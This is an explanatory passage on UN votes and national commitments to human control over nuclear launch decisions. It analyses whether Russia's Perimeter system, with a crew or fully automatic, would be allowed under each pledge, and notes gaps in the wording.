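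The vote on the resolution was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations. The nine against were the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel, North Korea, Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026) notes that every nuclear weapon state either opposed the resolution or abstained. Three of the nine governments had already promised human control, so a "no" vote doesn't prove that a state wants automatic launch.

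The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports that the American delegation explained its opposition to a broader resolution on military AI by warning of a "global governance regime" over a critical technology. This opposition was recent. Only Russia and North Korea voted against a text on military AI that a UN committee approved in 2024, according to the United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*.

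Diplomatic talks continued in 2026 but produced no stronger commitment. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) describes an informal exchange in Geneva in June, the first UN gathering on military AI. The review conference for the nuclear non-proliferation treaty had ended in May without consensus, according to Jiji Press' *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026). In October, an Indian delegate told the General Assembly's disarmament committee that "the decision to use nuclear weapons should be taken by humans".

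Russia supports some international principles for AI but has avoided any that would apply to Perimeter. The Assembly's resolution mentions promises by the United States, China, France and Britain, but none by Russia. Russia sponsored its own UN resolution on AI, which a committee approved in November 2026 by 79 votes to 57. That text explicitly excludes military uses, according to Yesina in the Russian outlet CNews.

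#### Would any of them forbid Perimeter?

None of these commitments legally binds Russia. The table shows how each would apply if Russia accepted the same wording. It compares Perimeter as Yarynich described it, where a crew makes the final decision, with a version that launches by itself.

| Commitment | Perimeter with a crew | Fully automatic version |
|---|---|---|
| US-China statement, 2024 | Allowed | Forbidden |
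| American, British and French policies | Doubtful | Forbidden |
| Section 1638 of the US defence act | Probably allowed | Contrary to it, if the system uses AI |
| UN resolution 80/23 | Probably allowed | Contrary to it |

Perimeter meets the US-China wording only because its crew still decides whether to fire. The American, British and French policies are stricter because they also cover the actions that inform the decision. In Perimeter, equipment performs those actions, and if nobody checks its findings, it is hard to claim that people controlled every critical step.

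A government determined to build the automatic version could still look for a way around the wording. It might argue that the leader who switched the system on in a crisis had made the decision to use nuclear weapons, and so had maintained human control. It might also argue that a rule requiring four of five signs is ordinary software, not AI. That would take the system outside section 1638 and perhaps outside the US-China statement, which came from a discussion of military AI. The software argument would not help with the UN resolution, because its demand for human control covers all nuclear command systems.

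The commitments also don't specify how much evidence or time the person must have. A president who approved a launch 30 seconds after a program counted three signs could satisfy the US-China statement without judging any of the evidence.
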